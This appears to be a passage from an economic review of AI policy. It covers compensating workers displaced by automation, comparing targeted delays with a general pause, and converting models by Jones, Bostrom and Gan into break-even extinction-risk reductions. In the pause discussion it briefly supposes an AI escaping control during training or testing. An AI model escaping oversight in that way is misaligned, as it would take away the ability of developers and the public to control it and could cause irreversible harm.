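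*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) calculates how heavily a government would have to tax workers whom AI makes more productive in order to keep everyone else's pay at its old level. As AI improves, the necessary tax rate rises at first, then falls because there is more income to share. The taxed workers are still better off than before AI. Compensation is therefore hardest when AI is good enough to replace many workers but not yet good enough to make the economy much richer.

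In practice, governments struggle to identify the people who need compensation. A US programme offers retraining, longer unemployment benefits and insurance against lower wages to workers who lose their jobs to trade. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that the programme's payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar workers lost to Chinese competition. All government benefits together replaced about ten cents of each dollar lost.

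General benefits are easier to run, but they also go to people the technology hasn't harmed, and they weaken the incentive to work. In Lehr and Restrepo's examples, the best response to automation includes raising the income tax that pays for such benefits by only about one percentage point. Paying people who weren't harmed would be less of a problem if AI displaced most workers, because most of the money would then go to people who needed it.

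Beraja and Zorzi estimate how much extra pay would help workers as much as the best tax on automation would. The average worker in an automated occupation would need about $19,000, or $1.1 trillion in total. They warn that this could be hard to afford, since it is about 40 times the budget of the trade programme. But the total is a one-off sum. At the 2% interest rate in their model, it equals about $22 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of what American workers earn in the model. A lack of political will and the difficulty of identifying the right people seem to be bigger obstacles than the amount of money.

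*The AI Layoff Trap* notes that payments can also discourage people from looking for new work. Retraining avoids this problem but takes longer, so the paper suggests paying people at first and retraining them over time.

Compensation doesn't answer the argument about learning because, although money can replace a lost salary, it can't restore a democracy ruined by disinformation or bring back people killed by an AI.

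### How these delays compare with a pause in AI

A general pause is a poor substitute for the policies in these models because it would be too short and too broad. In Lehr and Restrepo's model of routine jobs, fewer than 5% of affected workers move or retire in a year, so almost all of them would still be in the same jobs after a one-year pause. A pause would also stop improvements that threaten nobody's job. None of the four main models includes the lives that would be lost if a pause slowed medical progress.

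In a test closer to a pause, Lehr and Restrepo halved the actual speed of technological progress and imposed no tax. Welfare fell by 0.42% in the automation example and 0.05% in the Chinese one. A small tax does less harm because it prevents only the purchases that were barely worthwhile, and the government can return the revenue to people. Slower progress makes every machine more expensive and raises no revenue.

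The gains from gradual adoption are also small compared with the income a pause could lose. Beraja and Zorzi estimate an overall gain of 0.20% from slowing a technology that raises consumption by only about 5% over 40 years. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 5%, a year's delay would cause a lasting 3% loss of income, which is 15 times as large. A faster transition would make gradual adoption more valuable, but probably not by enough to justify delaying all AI.

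Slowing AI to protect workers makes the most sense if the government can't identify or compensate the people who lose out, and if the delay covers only the uses of AI that replace workers. The government should also announce the delay early, so that workers know which jobs are at risk and can save or retrain. A pause of uncertain length that covers all AI meets none of these conditions.

The chance to learn about harms is a better argument for a general pause, provided that the harm would be irreversible and researchers could learn about it without building the more dangerous system. If an AI might escape control during training or testing, restricting its use afterwards would be too late, so developers would have to wait before building it. Acemoglu and Lensman's figure of 40 to 60 years can't be used to decide how long they should wait, because in their model the technology keeps improving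 during the delay, and even the worst disaster leaves people alive to keep using the old technology.

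## The estimates in one unit, and the assumptions that move them

Results from models of AI's benefits come as risk cutoffs, waiting times, deaths or dollars, which makes them hard to compare. The main ones can be converted to a single measure, the break-even risk reduction, which is the number of percentage points by which a year's delay must lower extinction risk to be worthwhile. The conversions below are new calculations from the models' published inputs, and neither Jones nor Bostrom reports these figures.

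### The formula

Suppose a successful launch today would be worth S. If the risk of extinction is low, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by about

ρ + m − Y/S − G

Here ρ is the discount rate and m is the share of people who die during the year. The loss from delay includes ρ because everything after the launch comes a year later, and m because some people die before the launch. Y is the value people still get from living through the year of delay without AI. G is the proportion by which a year of ordinary economic growth raises S, since people will be slightly richer when AI arrives.

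For example, in Jones's model with γ at 2 and no medical benefits, the discount rate is 1% after subtracting births, and mortality adds another 1%. Success is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or 341.7, and a year of life today is worth 6, so Y/S is 1.756%. Starting 2% richer adds 0.167 to the value of success, so G is 0.049%. The break-even figure is 2 − 1.756 − 0.049, or about 0.20 percentage points.

All the figures in this table are percentages or percentage points, and they assume that the initial risk is low.

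| Model | ρ + m | Y/S | G | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 3 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Same, γ = 2 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Same, log utility | 2.00 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Jones, half the mortality, γ = 3 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Same, γ = 2 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Same, log utility | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Bostrom, 20 extra years of life | 2.50 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.83 |
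| Same, 1,400-year lives | 2.50 | 0.07 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Same, life twice as good, 3% discounting | 5.50 | 1.54 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Share of people who die each year | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| *Astronomical waste* | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0 | Below 0.0000001 |

*Astronomical waste*, in the last row, doesn't discount the future or count individual deaths, so a year of delay loses only that year, out of a future that could last more than a billion years.

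If AI didn't change economic growth, halving mortality in Jones's model would give exactly 0.5 points, because an extra 0.5% of people die during the year of delay. Faster growth adds 0.09 points if γ is 3, 0.15 if it is 2 and 0.63 with log utility.

Bostrom's 2.4 points also come from extra deaths, because his model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before AI and 0.07% after it. If the rate before AI is instead the actual 0.75%, the 2.4 falls to about 0.7, and the 4.0 in the row below falls to 2.2. The figure for 20 extra years becomes about 0.25 if AI prevents a third of actual deaths.

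The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts for rapid AI progress imply a lower figure than most of these. If AI raised growth to 5% and life expectancy in Jones's model by ten years, the break-even figure would be about 0.2 points with γ at 2 and 0.4 with log utility. Both figures are probably too high, because the calculation assumes the health gains come at once, whereas the panel forecast life expectancy in 2100.

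### Why a larger benefit has a limited effect

Suppose a year's delay reduces the value of success by 2.5%. If success is worth 1,000, the delay reduces expected value by 25, and each percentage point of extinction risk reduces it by 10. The delay must therefore lower the risk by 2.5 points to break even. If success is worth a million, the reductions are 25,000 and 10,000, so the break-even point is still 2.5 points.

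A larger benefit increases the loss from delay, but it increases the loss from extinction in the same proportion. Only the value of the year people spend waiting stays the same, and it matters less as the benefit grows. The break-even figure therefore approaches the sum of the discount rate and the mortality hazard but can't exceed it.

With log utility, Jones's planner would accept almost any risk of extinction for infinite consumption if the alternative were never having AI. But to get infinite consumption a year sooner, the planner would accept at most two extra percentage points of risk. With γ at 2 and no medical benefits, that maximum falls to 0.29 points.

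The same reasoning leads to Bostrom's limit of 34% on the risk at which people should launch, however good life after AI would be. At a 34% risk, research that cuts the risk by 10% a year lowers it at a rate of 3.6 points a year. (Over a full year the fall would be 3.4 points, because it slows as the risk shrinks.) Waiting also loses 3.6 points a year, because the discount rate and mortality add up to 5.5% but apply only to the 66% chance of success.

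For higher risks, the general formula is

(1 − p)(ρ + m − G) − Y/S

where p is the risk of launching today. With 1,400-year lives, the break-even figure falls from 2.4 points at a very low risk to 1.2 at a risk of 50%. It reaches zero at 97%, which is also Bostrom's cutoff for preferring AI to never having it. Above that risk, people would rather wait even if the year brought no safety progress.

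The discount rate raises the limit, but it doesn't always raise the break-even figure. If life after AI is longer but no better, the figure for 1,400-year lives is 2.4 points with or without 3% discounting. If life also becomes twice as good, the figure is 2.5 without discounting. It rises to 4.0 only when life is twice as good and people discount the future at 3%, because impatient people lose most from a delay when each year after AI would be much better than the year they spend waiting.

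### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from Jones's model with 10% growth, mortality halved and γ at 2, which gives 0.65 points. Each row changes one assumption to a setting from the models and examples discussed earlier.

| Assumption | Lower result | Higher result | Higher ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counted | Everyone equally, for a billion years: 0.0000001 | Jones's weights: 0.65 | About 6.5 million |
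| Pass-through | 25%: 0.16 | 200%: 1.30 | 8 |
| Mortality with AI | No change: 0.20 | 0.07% a year: 1.04 | 5 |
| Mortality today, which AI halves | 0.75%: 0.52 | 2.5%: 1.47 | 3 |
| γ | 3: 0.59 | 1: 1.13 | 2 |
| Growth with AI | 2%: 0.50 | Infinite consumption: 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Transition costs | Delay saves 0.20% of consumption for ever: 0.648 | Delay saves nothing: 0.652 | 1.01 |

Counting everyone equally has by far the largest effect. Jones also includes future people but discounts their welfare, so the first row changes both how many people count and how much weight they get. Pass-through has the second-largest effect because it multiplies the whole loss.

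How the other assumptions rank by their effect on the estimate depends partly on the starting point. If AI brought no medical benefits, going from a γ of 3 to log utility would raise the figure more than sixfold, from 0.11 to 0.73, instead of doubling it. Growth also matters more with log utility. Going from 2% growth to infinite consumption would then raise the figure from 0.5 points to 2.

The discount rate has little effect here. Lowering it enough to raise Jones's risk cutoff to about 91% lowers the break-even figure only from 0.65 points to 0.51. A patient planner has more to gain from AI but also more to lose from extinction, and so has less reason to hurry.

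The transition-cost figure is Beraja and Zorzi's estimate of the gain from slowing automation, and the table generously assumes that a year's delay would secure all of that gain permanently. But a delay that permanently improved life after AI could be far more valuable. If a year spent preparing laws and institutions made a successful outcome 1% better for ever, it would offset a full percentage point, more than the 0.65 points lost to the delay.

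Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a similar argument in *Technology Speed Limits*, without putting a number on it. They suggest that expanding a technology slowly gives people time to introduce laws and policies or find technical ways to reduce harm.

### Pauses that never end, and AI that people cancel

The upper limit assumes that AI arrives exactly a year late. If the pause might become permanent, the risk cutoff matters again, because it measures how much people lose by never having AI. A 5% chance of a permanent pause adds about 4.9 points to the break-even figure with 1,400-year lives, but only about 0.2 points in Jones's model with γ at 2 and no medical benefits.

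People who expect very long lives therefore have good reason to worry that a pause would never end, and that risk could matter more to them than a year of delay. People who expect AI mainly to make them richer have much less to lose, unless their utility is close to logarithmic.

A year of waiting might also show that AI is too dangerous to launch at all. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company learns about the dangers of its technology both by expanding it and by waiting. It can't undo an expansion, so going slowly keeps open the option of stopping. They find that a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn more gives the best guarantee against bad outcomes when regulators don't know exactly what the company wants or how it learns.

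Cancelling a deadly AI saves lives but forgoes the benefits of a safe one. With γ at 2 and no medical benefits, cancelling is worth about 95% as much as making the AI safe, because life without AI is almost as good. If safe AI would instead extend lives to 1,400 years, cancelling is worth only 3% as much as making it safe.

Suppose a year's wait would show for certain whether an AI was deadly, and people would then either launch it or give it up for good. Under Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan and death rates, the wait would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 45%. Using the actual death rate for the year lowers that threshold to about 19%. In Jones's model without medical benefits, the threshold is 0.2%.

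Existing AI can also make delay more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of training a more capable model from the danger of continuing to use the current one. A pause postpones the first danger but leaves people exposed to the second. If current systems had a 0.5% chance a year of causing extinction, and a successful launch would end that danger, the break-even figure would rise by about half a percentage point. The danger wouldn't count against a pause if a successful launch left it unchanged.

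### Which combinations favour acceleration

The case for hurrying is strongest for someone who counts only people alive now, expects AI to defeat ageing and make life much better, and discounts the future. For them, Bostrom's assumptions and the actual death rate put the loss from a year's delay at 2.2 points. If they think the risk is 2%, a year's delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it removed all of it. If they think the risk is 10%, the delay would have to remove a little under a fifth of it to be worthwhile.

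Economic growth can justify moving quickly even without medical benefits, but only if extra consumption stays valuable to people who are already rich. The break-even figure is 1.3 points with log utility and 30% growth, but less than 0.3 points with γ = 2, however fast the economy grows.

Delay looks better if AI brings only modest medical progress, if γ is 2 or more, or if a pause postpones only some of the benefits. If a year of safety work cut a risk from 10% to 9%, that would more than justify the delay in all of Jones's cases except the one with log utility and half the mortality, where the harm and benefit of delay would be almost equal. It would also justify the delay for 1,400-year lives at the actual death rate, but not at Bostrom's 2.5% rate.

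The same one-point reduction easily justifies a year's delay for someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, even if AI would end other extinction risks of 0.1% a year. Such a person would favour acceleration only if they thought that delay does almost nothing for safety, or that it brings other serious dangers.

Gan stresses that nobody knows how much a year of safety work would achieve. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the danger from a given model halves every 2.9 months if a company puts all its computing power into safety research. One halving would cut a 10% risk by five percentage points, more than any figure in the first table. But the scenario relies on judgements rather than measurements, and safety research could be far less productive.

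### Results that are not strictly comparable

Jones includes people who will be born later, while Bostrom considers only people alive now. This difference matters less than it seems to, because Jones's formula gives the same break-even figures for a single person who doesn't care about future generations, if she discounts her own future at 1% a year and has a 1% annual chance of dying.

They differ more in how they treat income. Bostrom leaves it out except when he assumes that AI improves each year of life, and people in his model gain nothing from ordinary growth while they wait for AI. At a very low initial risk, his γ of 0.26 for length of life would reduce the break-even figures by about a quarter, from 2.4 points to 1.8 and from 4.0 to 2.9. This is a different parameter from Jones's γ, which applies to consumption.

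The 0.75-point figure is based on counting a death during the delay as equal to a death from extinction. This is reasonable if AI would make old people young again, because everyone would then lose about the same number of years. If people who died during the delay lost only ten years each, and extinction took an average of 50 years from each person, the figure would fall to 0.15 points.

In Houlden's extension of Jones's work, the AI poses a risk every year instead of only at launch. Cutting an annual risk from 1% to 0.9% removes about 0.9 percentage points of total risk if people use the AI for ten years, and 2.7 points if they use it for 40. The equivalent of his pauses in the table therefore depends on how long people use the AI.

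Gan's estimate of the cost of delay can't be converted to the common unit without another assumption. In one version of Gan's scenario, a company does safety research before continuing development, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. Gan doesn't say how much those services are worth compared with human survival, and the 13% leaves out later cures and economic growth.
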